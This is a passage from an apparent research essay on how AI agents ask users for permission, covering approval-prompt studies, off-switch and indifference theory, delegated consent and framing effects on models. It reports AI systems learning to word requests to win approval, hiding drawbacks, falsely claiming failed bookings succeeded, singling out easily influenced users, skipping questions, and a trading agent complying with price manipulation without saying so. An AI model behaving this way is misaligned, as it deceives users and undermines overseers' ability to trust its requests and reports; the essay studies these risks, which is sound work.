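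The rules protected people so little because most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules, so participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that the assistant carried out.

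Participants who strongly objected to a kind of action could ban it and never see the prompt, so those who did see prompts may have been more willing to approve them. But this can't explain the whole difference. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions. Even if we count all 31 as refusals and the 15 overreach actions allowed automatically as approvals, the group that could set rules let through 60.4% of overreach, compared with 40.3% for people who decided every request by hand.

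Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, which could also have skewed the comparison. But among the participants from the original random assignment, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them were in the standing-rules group. Some difference between the designs seems to have made people more willing to approve. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already taken precautions, but the study can't test this because the designs differed in several ways at once.

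These results count against the claim that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. People who answered all 18 prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, and people who answered about 11 after setting rules approved the largest. But the session lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to test the effect of prompt fatigue. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts than at the start, so cutting hundreds of prompts a day to a few dozen might still help.

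Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because Yan counted any action that the assigned tasks didn't call for, even if the participant would welcome it. For example, 88% of people in the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The approvals for reading private messages are more worrying. In the first group, 35% let the assistant read them, compared with 74% of those who saw the same prompt after choosing an "ask" rule.

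### A "never" that became a yes

Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether they would want an assistant to do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts matched an action the participant had answered "never" to. Participants approved 24 of these prompts, and nearly half of the group approved at least one.

They may have changed their minds after seeing a particular case, but the description had also changed. The earlier question described the assistant reading private messages "to fill in some details for you" and stated that the user hadn't asked it to touch them. The later prompt described the action as "Read your private messages" and didn't repeat that the user hadn't asked for it. Because the timing, situation and wording all changed together, the study can't show which of them led people to say yes after they had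 said "never".

Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs. As with the cookie banners that hid one of the options, feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well a design protects its user.

### Does wording alone change the answer?

No published experiment seems to have varied the wording of an AI agent's request while keeping the action and the other evidence the same. Hossain and colleagues changed how much people saw and how the interface organised it. Yan used the same description of each action in all three designs and suggests varying the wording in future experiments.

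The closest evidence comes from phone apps, whose developers can add their own explanation when they ask for access to a camera or contacts. Research by Yusra Elbitar at the German research centre CISPA found that whether people tap "allow" or "deny" often depends largely on the wording, according to *The power of words* (Theobald, 2025). Wording may well affect how people answer agents' requests too. But an app usually asks for continuing access to one thing, such as the camera, while an agent asks about one action after another. If people barely read the later prompts, the wording might matter less, or a familiar-sounding prompt title might matter more.

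An experiment could settle this by showing people the same proposed deletion under one of two accurate titles, "Delete 4,000 files" or "Clean up old exports", chosen at random. The user would have to want some of the deletions and not others. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether a title helped people decide or just made them more likely to approve.

The study would also need to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe approvals from 55% to 65%, it would need about 370 decisions on unsafe requests for each title, or more if the same people made several of them. Hossain and colleagues had 120 for each interface, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points. If each person saw only one unsafe request, as in Anthropic's experiment, the study would need about 740 people.

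## Why might an AI system learn to game its own requests?

One informal proposal for making AI safe is a household robot that acts only on its owner's informed consent. She consents to an act if she wants the robot to do it and understands the consequences. Until she consents, the robot does nothing. It doesn't even ask what a command means until she has agreed to discuss her commands. If she invites it to talk about how it could help, it still doesn't pry into her private life, although it might learn the most about her values that way.

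The robot may infer her consent. If it needed explicit consent for everything, she would have to approve each movement of its arm, and it would ask about cream every morning even though it knows how she takes her coffee. An explicit yes isn't always real consent, since people can say yes under duress. Explicit consent is useful mainly because it reduces misunderstandings, which matters most when the stakes are high.

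The proposal has several acknowledged difficulties. To infer consent, the robot has to work out what its owner believes and wants from behaviour that isn't always rational, which is about as hard as learning her values and acting on them directly. Also, nobody understands all the consequences of an act. A trip to buy bananas will eventually change which cities hurricanes hit, through long chains of tiny effects. The owner can consent to the trip without knowing this, but presumably not without knowing that the robot's route would foreseeably cause an economic collapse, and it is hard to say exactly how the two cases differ. It is also unclear what the robot should do about a baby who needs a clean nappy and can't consent, or about acts that affect everyone.

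A deeper problem is that the definition depends on the owner's state of mind, which the robot can change by talking to her. Like the babysitter in *Consent across power differentials*, the robot can influence any sign it uses to check her wishes, even if it means well. Its only power may be that it knows more or predicts better, as an agent might after seeing thousands of people answer approval prompts. The essay doesn't claim to have a solution, but it suggests that respecting someone takes more than a single agreement, because she needs room to change her mind later. It also suggests that the only full remedy may be to remove the difference in power, which probably isn't completely possible.

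### What a reward for agreement teaches

Suppose a company trains an agent by giving it a reward of 1 each time a user approves a request and 0 each time she refuses. Training then pushes the agent towards the wording most likely to get a yes. The reward depends only on the user's answer, so the agent gets the same reward whether she would love or regret the act she approved.

For example, say that each act the agent proposes has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −2. If *a* and *u* are again the rates at which she approves good and bad acts, then, per request,

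agent's average reward = 0.6*a* + 0.4*u*

user's average gain = 0.6*a* − 0.8*u*

Both rise with *a*, so the agent learns something useful from the reward. But when *u* rises, the user loses twice what the agent gains. The table compares four messages, and its middle rows use the approval rates of the two invented prompts from the first section.

| Message | Good acts approved | Bad acts approved | Agent's average reward | User's average gain |
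|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her judge perfectly | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Version A | 90% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Version B | 97% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Always gets a yes | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The more reward one of these messages earns the agent, the less the user gains from it. The agent could also earn more by proposing better acts. If it kept version A and raised the share of good acts from 60% to 80%, its reward would rise from 0.62 to 0.76. But switching to version B would raise it to 0.82 without any improvement in its proposals, and rewording a request is usually easier than improving them.

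An agent can learn to game its requests even if its reward doesn't mention approval. If it is rewarded for finishing tasks, it still needs approval along the way, so messages that win approval help it earn the reward. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* makes a more general version of this point about hypothetical AI systems with broad abilities. If such a system's goal involves dealing with people, it has an incentive by default to influence them in whatever way serves the goal. Even a system that follows instructions has an incentive to get its user to give easier ones, because it is more likely to succeed at those.

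Training can produce this behavior without any planning by the agent. Suppose 99% of an agent's requests start out in version A's style and 1% in version B's, and after each round of training, each style's share of requests equals its share of the yeses in the previous round. Version B's style gets about 1.33 times as many yeses per request as version A's, so it makes up more than half of all requests after 17 rounds and 98% after 30. A company that tests wordings on its users and keeps the one that gets the most yeses makes this shift happen faster.

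*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. It has an *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. The agent that drifts from version A to version B has an incentive to mislead people but may not intend to. A system may also never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover the rewarded behaviour.

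According to Carroll and colleagues, the incentive to game requests also depends on how much power the system has over people and how long a period its reward covers. An agent rewarded for each prompt separately can gain only from how it words that prompt. If its reward depended on a year of approvals, it could also gain by making trivial requests for the first month, until the user stopped reading them.

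### What happens when people train models on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could improve their later ratings of the chatbot. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

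The researchers then made only some users easy to influence. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else normal advice. A company that read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

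The researchers designed these simulated users to reward manipulation. The experiments show that a model can quickly learn such tactics in training when they are rewarded, but they can't show how often real people would reward them. The simulated users were also rating replies, not giving permission.

There is more evidence on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Many companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.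 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on the second model's scores increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the main model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. Version B's style spreads for the same reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing models around people's well-being, points out that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

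However, the habit may start before a model is trained on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every stage of training in models whose developers have published the whole process, and finds that most of it appears before any preference training, while the model is learning to predict text and then to imitate example answers. This doesn't contradict the proof about RLHF, which concerns what happens to a tendency the model already has. But if the finding also holds for commercial models, an agent could learn manipulative ways of asking by imitating people who ask that way, and taking approval out of the reward would leave those habits in place.

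### How persuasive current systems are

An incentive to influence people matters more if the system is good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved people's views on British policy questions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated chat did. The AI models moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

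The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged almost 300 words and arrived immediately, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Approval prompts are short, so an agent would lose most of this advantage. But even with those limits, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, so a short prompt could still be more persuasive than most people expect.

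The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people's views changed than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell which partners had made false claims. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that people judge an agent's requests better when they see more evidence. The results probably differ because Hossain and colleagues picked evidence that would help people judge, whereas the AI persuaders picked claims that would persuade them.

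Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade people, and none of the conversations asked for consent. The share of people who donated anything, which is the donation result closest to a yes-or-no request, was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for political persuasion but less so for permission requests, because an agent asking to delete a folder only has to influence the user until they click "allow".

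### Deciding that no question is needed

An agent that is allowed to infer consent can avoid refusals more reliably by not asking. Users refuse 38% of requests with version A, but the agent can go ahead every time if it decides that the user's original instruction already covers the act. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks therefore gains from reading instructions broadly, while the user's average gain in the example falls from 0.38 to −0.20.

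This is hard to police because skipping the question is sometimes right. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an agent that cares only about its user's interests does better by not always asking. The user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent doesn't. The agent knows whether its deletion code is the old kind or the new kind, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

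| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best choice is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Old code can't do much damage, even on the wrong system.

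But the example assumes that the agent can't tell her which code it has. If the request said so, she would approve only the two matching combinations, and the average would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the agent can pass on everything it has observed, leaving every decision to a rational user costs nothing. So an agent's reason for not asking is often that it can't ask well, and a better question would remove the reason. (A slightly better question might not. They also show that allowing a limited amount of communication can make the best agent ask less often.)

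There is some evidence that current models respect a clear rule about when to ask. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), models had to follow a policy that said when they needed approval, and they acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. But a stated policy leaves much less room for interpretation than an instruction like "clean up my disk", and the result doesn't show what models would do after training that rewarded them for not asking.

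### The case for asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that a well-designed AI would have reason to ask before acting. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

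The act described earlier is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. If the robot does it unasked, the average result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If the robot switches itself off, the result is 0. If it asks someone who knows whether the act would be good for her, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Asking helps even if the robot is 95% sure that the act is good, since acting unasked is then worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than acting unasked or switching off, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

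The argument works only if her answer depends on what the act is worth to her. If she says yes with some fixed probability *p*, whether the act is good or bad, asking is worth −0.2 × *p*, which is never better than doing nothing. An asker that can get a yes to anything has made *p* equal to 1, so asking is worth −0.2, the same as acting without asking. Partial influence over the answer can also make asking harmful. If people approved 97% of good acts and 86% of bad ones (the share of Anthropic's testers who approved a planted dangerous command), asking would be worth about −0.11, and the user would be better off if the agent dropped the idea.

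In the original game, the robot has no reason to influence her answer like this, because they share the same payoff and a misleading message would hurt them both. Training on approval removes that shared payoff by rewarding the agent for getting a yes. The agent then shapes her answers, so they no longer provide the information that made asking worthwhile.

Poor answers can also weaken a well-meaning robot's reasons to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it ought to do and the toddler is a bad judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. A user who clicks "allow" out of habit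 gives an agent some grounds for treating her like the toddler, even if the agent's own prompts caused the habit.

### A condition against influencing the answer

If we require that an agent not influence the answer improperly, we need to say what counts as improper. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, try to do this for requests to shut down. Their main example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking, much like the companion apps that begged users to stay. The chatbot could avoid shutdown by ignoring a user's request, or by shaping the conversation so that the user never makes one.

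They set three conditions, which carry over fairly easily to consent:

- **Obedience.** If she says no, the agent stops, and so does anything it has set running.
- **Vigilance.** She says no whenever, on the information she has, going ahead would be worse for her on average than stopping. The agent has to behave in a way that keeps this true.
- **Caution.** Stopping never leaves her worse off than some neutral starting point, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

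Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions won't make the person worse off on average than that starting point. They also explain why good results alone aren't enough. In their example, a chatbot manipulates the user, works out what she really wanted, and then does the opposite of what she said. It shuts down exactly when it should, but she isn't in control, and if she wanted it to obey her, it has failed her completely.

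The conditions still allow considerable influence. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could manipulate someone's mood or her other decisions if it did enough good to compensate. Because vigilance depends on the information she has, the developer in the earlier example who limits bad recommendations just enough to keep her willing would also meet the conditions. She never approves an act that looks bad on her information, and her average gain is zero, which is all the proof guarantees.

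The conditions are also hard to put into practice. To check that someone refuses whenever she should, the agent has to know what is good for her, and if it knew that reliably, it would hardly need to ask.

### Taking away the agent's stake

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to the answer. In the method that Carey and Everitt call utility indifference, the designers give the agent a compensating reward when the person says no. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a successful deletion and succeeds 90% of the time, so a yes is worth 9 points on average. If a refusal also earns 9 points, the agent gains nothing by changing the person's answer. The amount has to be exactly right. If a refusal earned 8 points, the agent would still average one point more from a yes, and if it earned 10, the agent would do best to word its requests so that the person refuses.

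Even with perfect compensation, an indifferent agent would earn the same reward for all four messages in the first table, so it has no more reason to write the one that lets her judge perfectly than the one that always gets a yes. It would probably write whatever was shortest, or whatever it had picked up by imitation. To prove that indifference keeps people in control, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an agent with nothing to gain from the answer will leave people able to judge well. It seems reasonable to assume that such an agent won't deliberately manipulate people, but not that it will avoid vague prompts.

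An agent with this kind of compensation also plans as if the answer will be yes. It might start a helper program before asking, and the program might carry on after she refuses. A variant called causal indifference avoids this by having the agent prepare for both answers while ignoring its own effect on which one it gets. Carroll and colleagues describe such approaches as hiding an incentive instead of removing it, since the agent's words still affect the answer even though its planning ignores that effect. Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to inform anyone.

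A cruder scheme would give the agent the same reward for every answer. But then the agent would no longer learn from its users' answers which acts to propose, even though many of those answers reflect what people want.

Rewarding the agent when the answer is right would be better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tried something similar with exam-style questions and programming problems, where the researchers knew the correct solutions. When they rewarded correctness instead of an imperfect proxy for it, people were much less likely to approve wrong answers. The model's explanations on the exam-style questions were also generally unconvincing, because training didn't reward it for explaining itself. A company can rarely do this with permission requests, because it usually doesn't know which acts the user really wanted.

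A company whose product looks better when it finishes more tasks benefits from each yes, even if its agent is indifferent to the answer. If the company tries several such agents and releases the one whose requests people approve most often, it reintroduces the incentive to get a yes.

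## Is an AI model that answers for a person harder to steer?

If people approve requests without reading them, a company could have a second model answer some of the requests instead. In this arrangement, called delegated consent, the model predicts or decides what the user would permit, and the user sees only the requests the model leaves to her, as under the automated review in Yan's study. The model doesn't get tired after many prompts or worry that refusing is rude, but it may predict the user's answers badly, and wording, defaults and rank may influence it much as they influence people.

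### Predicting what a user would permit

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which personal data people would let an agent share. They asked 205 people in the United States to help train an imaginary personal assistant. After answering questions meant to get them thinking about privacy, participants decided, in 20 scenarios, what data the assistant could pass to tools such as a tax program or a travel site. Every scenario included a warning that the assistant might request data it didn't need, and in five scenarios it did.

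For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once, in which case they would be asked again next time. The researchers built and tested their predictor using only the "always" and "never" answers, a total of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. One part of the predictor was a language model that read the user's earlier decisions and a short description of her, including her age and attitude to privacy. The other part used collaborative filtering, the method shops use to recommend films, to predict what she would allow based on the choices of people who had answered like her.

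| | Correct predictions | Allowed, of requests the user allowed | Allowed, of requests the user refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "allow" | 69.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictor with no earlier decisions | 66.9% | 65.7% | 30.6% |
| With decisions from 1 to 4 scenarios | 77.7% | 79.1% | 25.4% |
| With all her earlier decisions | 85.1% | 85.2% | 15.2% |

When the predictor had none of the user's own decisions to work from, it was right slightly less often than a rule that allows everything, but it allowed far fewer of the requests she had refused. With her full history, it still allowed about one in seven of the requests she had refused. When it answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 26% of requests and left the rest to her.

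The predictor was almost always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but nearly everyone was willing to share those, so a simple rule would have done nearly as well. It did much worse on data that people disagreed about, with 59% accuracy for payment details and 64% for employment details. When it was wrong about payment details, it had usually refused a request that the user had allowed. It also did poorly for people whose answers varied from one area of life to another, and was right only 49% of the time for one of them.

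These figures also leave out the hardest cases. On average, participants chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time, so more than half of their answers were one-off decisions. A person who says "ask me next time" either hasn't settled on an answer or wants to keep making the decision herself, and the study can't show how well a model would handle such requests.

A model that correctly predicts a person's answer can also reproduce that person's mistake. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that learned from those answers could predict them perfectly and still share data the task didn't need.

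Wu and colleagues suggest that the collaborative filtering in their system should be unaffected by wording, because it uses standard labels such as "passport information" rather than the request itself. They didn't test this, and something still has to choose the label for each request. If a tool asks for a home address as "delivery details", the label may depend on that wording.

### Gains and losses

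No study in this section tested whether rewording a permission request changes the answer a model gives for a user, so the evidence on steering comes from related tasks. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six language models the same four scenarios they gave students, each with a safe option and a gamble. Unlike the students, the models saw every scenario in both gain and loss wording. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, depending on how many information cards it could open first.

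| | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

When the students opened at most one card, their gap was 19 points, smaller than any model's gap with no cards. This gives no reason to think that these models are harder to steer than people. It also doesn't show that people are harder to steer, because the students' gap mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and order.

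The gap was usually smaller with more information, though not for GPT-4o-mini. As with the students, the cards' bias against the gamble may explain part of this. Rewording the scenarios while keeping the gain or loss framing changed one model's no-card gap by as much as 50 points.

All six models are older and answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. If that holds more widely, newer agents may be less affected by such wording.

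The percentages also mean different things for people and models. A 50-point gap among people means that many would give the same answer either way, so a persuasive wording doesn't sway them. A model's percentages describe repeated answers from one system. If that system answers for a million users, a wording that sways it could work for most of them at once, unless its answers depend on each user's history.

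### When another agent is asking

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, found no detectable effect of rewording an appeal. They ran 1,049 negotiations among fifteen AI agents, in which one agent held $100 and another tried to raise money from it. In about half the games the requester pleaded for one identifiable person, and in the rest for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Requesters named a particular person in 80% of their turns when pleading for an individual and 44% when pleading for a group, but they raised 19.8% of the money for the individual and 22.0% for the group.

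The researchers call these results equivalent because their test rules out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In this game that is about $6.50, almost a third of the average transfer of about $21, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The psychological effect that inspired the comparison, a greater willingness to help one identified person, is disputed in humans, so people might not have responded to the change either.

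The amount transferred depended much more on which model held the money than on who asked for it. The model holding the money explained 47% of the variation, and the requester's identity explained 2% (22% and 4% without the most extreme agents). The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on conversations in which the assistant always plays the persuader. This raised the share of its money that it gave away from 12% to 84%. A company that trains its assistant to sell things might therefore make it worse at refusing on a user's behalf, and standard tests for harmful requests wouldn't reveal this, because asking for a donation is harmless.

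The holders were told to keep as much money as possible, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A model that refused every permission request would also block the ones its user wanted to approve.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), an unfinished manuscript about a simulated silver market, reports a clearer effect of framing. A small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, acted as a trader for Deutsche Bank and received scripted messages from UBS asking it to help manipulate the price. The basic request was "Can you help me push silver down?", and most versions added a reason.

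| What UBS added | Requests the agent went along with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Both banks gain if the price drops | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| The same, with credit to the agent | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| Both banks lose if the price stays up | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| The same, with responsibility placed on the agent | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The plain request gives no reason, unlike the others, so it is fairer to compare the gain and loss versions. The agent went along with the loss versions about 15 percentage points more often. "Going along" means trading in the direction UBS wanted, which doesn't prove that the agent meant to help.

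Rewording only the latest request raised the model's estimated chance of agreeing from 18% to between 25% and 30%. When the framing was in the earlier conversation and the latest request was neutral, the chance averaged 41%. Someone could therefore influence the answer long before making the request, and a reviewer who checked only the final message would miss most of that influence.

The agent's replies were a poor guide to its actions. In all 20 cases where it complied after UBS placed responsibility on it, it had not said in its message that it would. Framing had no detectable effect on the trades of a second model, Ministral 3 14B, but Margolin ran only five simulations of each version with that model, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

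### Defaults and rank

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested whether models keep a number already filled in for them. Seven models each chose how much, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared resource or contribute to a shared fund. Filling in a number generally made the models more likely to choose it, but the strength of the effect depended on the sentence accompanying the number.

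For example, the researchers filled in 26 in the first game, although the game gives no reason to choose that number. GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27% when it was described as "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want", and 88% when the wording was "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another". Both wordings leave the model equally free to change the number. On average, defaults had the least influence in both games when the prompt included the wording "select whatever number you prefer".

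Changing a number takes a model no real effort, so avoiding effort can't explain why it keeps the default. It may treat the default as advice or as an instruction, but we can't tell which from the study. The models made a single choice with reasoning switched off, so the results could differ for an agent that reasons before it acts. Montero-Porras and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cherep and colleagues, in which defaults and suggestions could influence AI agents' choices substantially more than people's.

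*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports a smaller effect from the requester's rank. Models played pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, and one tried to persuade the other. With GPT-5 in both roles, the higher-ranking speaker succeeded 18.2% of the time and the lower-ranking one 15.7%. With the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 30.9% and 25.0%. Models also complied with unsafe requests slightly more often when the requester had the higher rank.

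GPT-5 judged who had been persuaded, and human reviewers agreed with such verdicts only about four times in five, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence. A plain instruction to resist the influence of rank cut GPT-5's persuasion rate to under 2% for both kinds of speaker, but it had much less effect on smaller models. Rank can also be a good reason to agree, since a manager may be entitled to a file that a colleague isn't, but an outside agent can easily claim a title it doesn't hold.

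### Why some tasks show an effect and others don't

The results include a 27-point gap in choices between gambles, a $2 difference in donations and a higher probability of picking 26. These are different quantities, so averaging them into a single measure of how easily models are steered would be a mistake.

The tasks differ in how much factors other than the wording determine the answer. The holders in the negotiation had a clear instruction to keep their money, and the appeal changed who would benefit but not what the holder would lose by giving. In the gain-loss scenarios, neither option was clearly better, and the wording described the outcomes the model had to compare. The trading agent had instructions to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit, which could conflict when UBS proposed a profitable manipulation. In the number games, many answers were defensible, and defaults had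 less influence when the models had only three numbers to choose from.

This pattern fits what prospect theory suggests about people, that wording matters most when the options are close. If the same is true of models, a model would be hard to steer on a request that its user has clearly forbidden and easier to steer on one that her instructions don't settle. The unsettled requests are also the ones where consent matters most. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and measured different things. Researchers could test it by repeating the negotiation after telling the holder to give whatever it judges reasonable, as Sadab and colleagues suggest.

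### A correct prediction of a yes

Even a model that nobody could steer would only predict what its user would say. Suppose it correctly predicts that she would lend her car to a traveller who asked. If it hands over the keys without asking her, she still hasn't waived her right to the car. At most she has given hypothetical consent, and if her answer depends on the wording, there are two correct predictions and the model has to pick one. A prediction alone also seems unlikely to count as the "clear affirmative action" that European privacy law requires for consent, particularly if it is based on what similar people allowed.

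If a person authorises a model to answer for her, its answer counts as her permission because she authorised it, not because it predicted her correctly. If she tells the model to approve any calendar request that it is 95% sure she would allow, she has arguably accepted that it will sometimes be wrong. But if it shares her bank details because it correctly predicts that she wouldn't mind, it has gone beyond what she authorised.

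Wu and colleagues would let users overrule the predictor, but this helps only if users notice what it has decided. Someone must also first ask the user to let the predictor decide for her. An asker could game that request like any other, and would have more to gain because a single yes would replace all the later ones.

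## How can a consent request be made hard to game?

One way to make a request harder to game is to limit what the asker may choose. Such limits can help even when the user is tired and the developer wants a yes, unlike a user's insistence on better odds or a reward scheme that gives an agent no stake in the answer.

| Safeguard | What the asker can no longer choose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Words that suit the person or the moment | Fits unusual acts badly and soon looks familiar |
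| Both figures together | Which half of an outcome to mention | Longer text, and the order may still matter |
| Two-wording test | The one wording that gets a yes | Twice the questions and more good acts refused |
| Independent record | Which facts to report | False alarms, and some violations it misses |
| Comprehension check | Whether to count a yes from someone who misunderstood | A minute or two per request |
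| Limit on repeats | How many chances to get a yes | Blocks some reasonable second requests |
| Cooling-off period | A moment when she is rushed or upset | Delay |
| Approval of the whole plan | How to split the plan up | Errors of detail are easy to miss |
| Equal buttons, nothing pre-selected | Which answer takes less effort | An extra decision for people who would accept the default |
| Withdrawal and undo | Whether the yes is final | Storage and upkeep, and some acts have no undo |

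### The words

With a fixed template, an AI agent supplies only a folder's name, and the harness that runs its commands fills in a standard question such as "Delete 4,000 files from this folder?" This prevents the agent from calling the same act a clean-up for one user and a deletion for another.

Something still has to decide which template applies. An agent could get files deleted by moving them to a temporary folder that the computer empties overnight, and the user would see only the template for moving files. Sorting actions by their real consequences is difficult. Yan had a language model label agents' tools by what they can do, such as delete or spend. On 100 new tools, some of them deliberately ambiguous, it matched human reviewers on the main action 90% of the time but on the full set of actions only 69%. It also relied only on the tool developers' descriptions, so a developer could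 disguise a dangerous tool with a harmless name.

A template stops the agent from choosing the wording, but the company can still test ten templates and keep the one that gets the most yeses.

Another approach is to give both halves of an outcome, as the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp recommend for survival and death rates. The experimental results conflict. Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked 155 people at an Israeli train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read that 85% of his students pass first time, and others that 15% fail. Two more groups read both figures, in opposite orders. Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, ran a similar experiment with 400 people online. They read or heard about beef that was 80% lean or 20% fat, and about a basketball player who makes 70% of his free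 throws or misses 30%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more favourable people were under the positive version.

| | One figure | Both figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driving instructor, written | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Beef and basketball, written | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Beef and basketball, spoken | 1.18 | 0.09 |

Adding the second figure appeared to barely reduce the gap in the first experiment but to nearly eliminate it in the other. Each group was small enough for chance to explain much of this difference. A rough average that gives more weight to the more precise results puts the gap at about 0.9 with one figure and 0.24 with both. So giving both probably helps a good deal, at least for ratings of beef and driving instructors.

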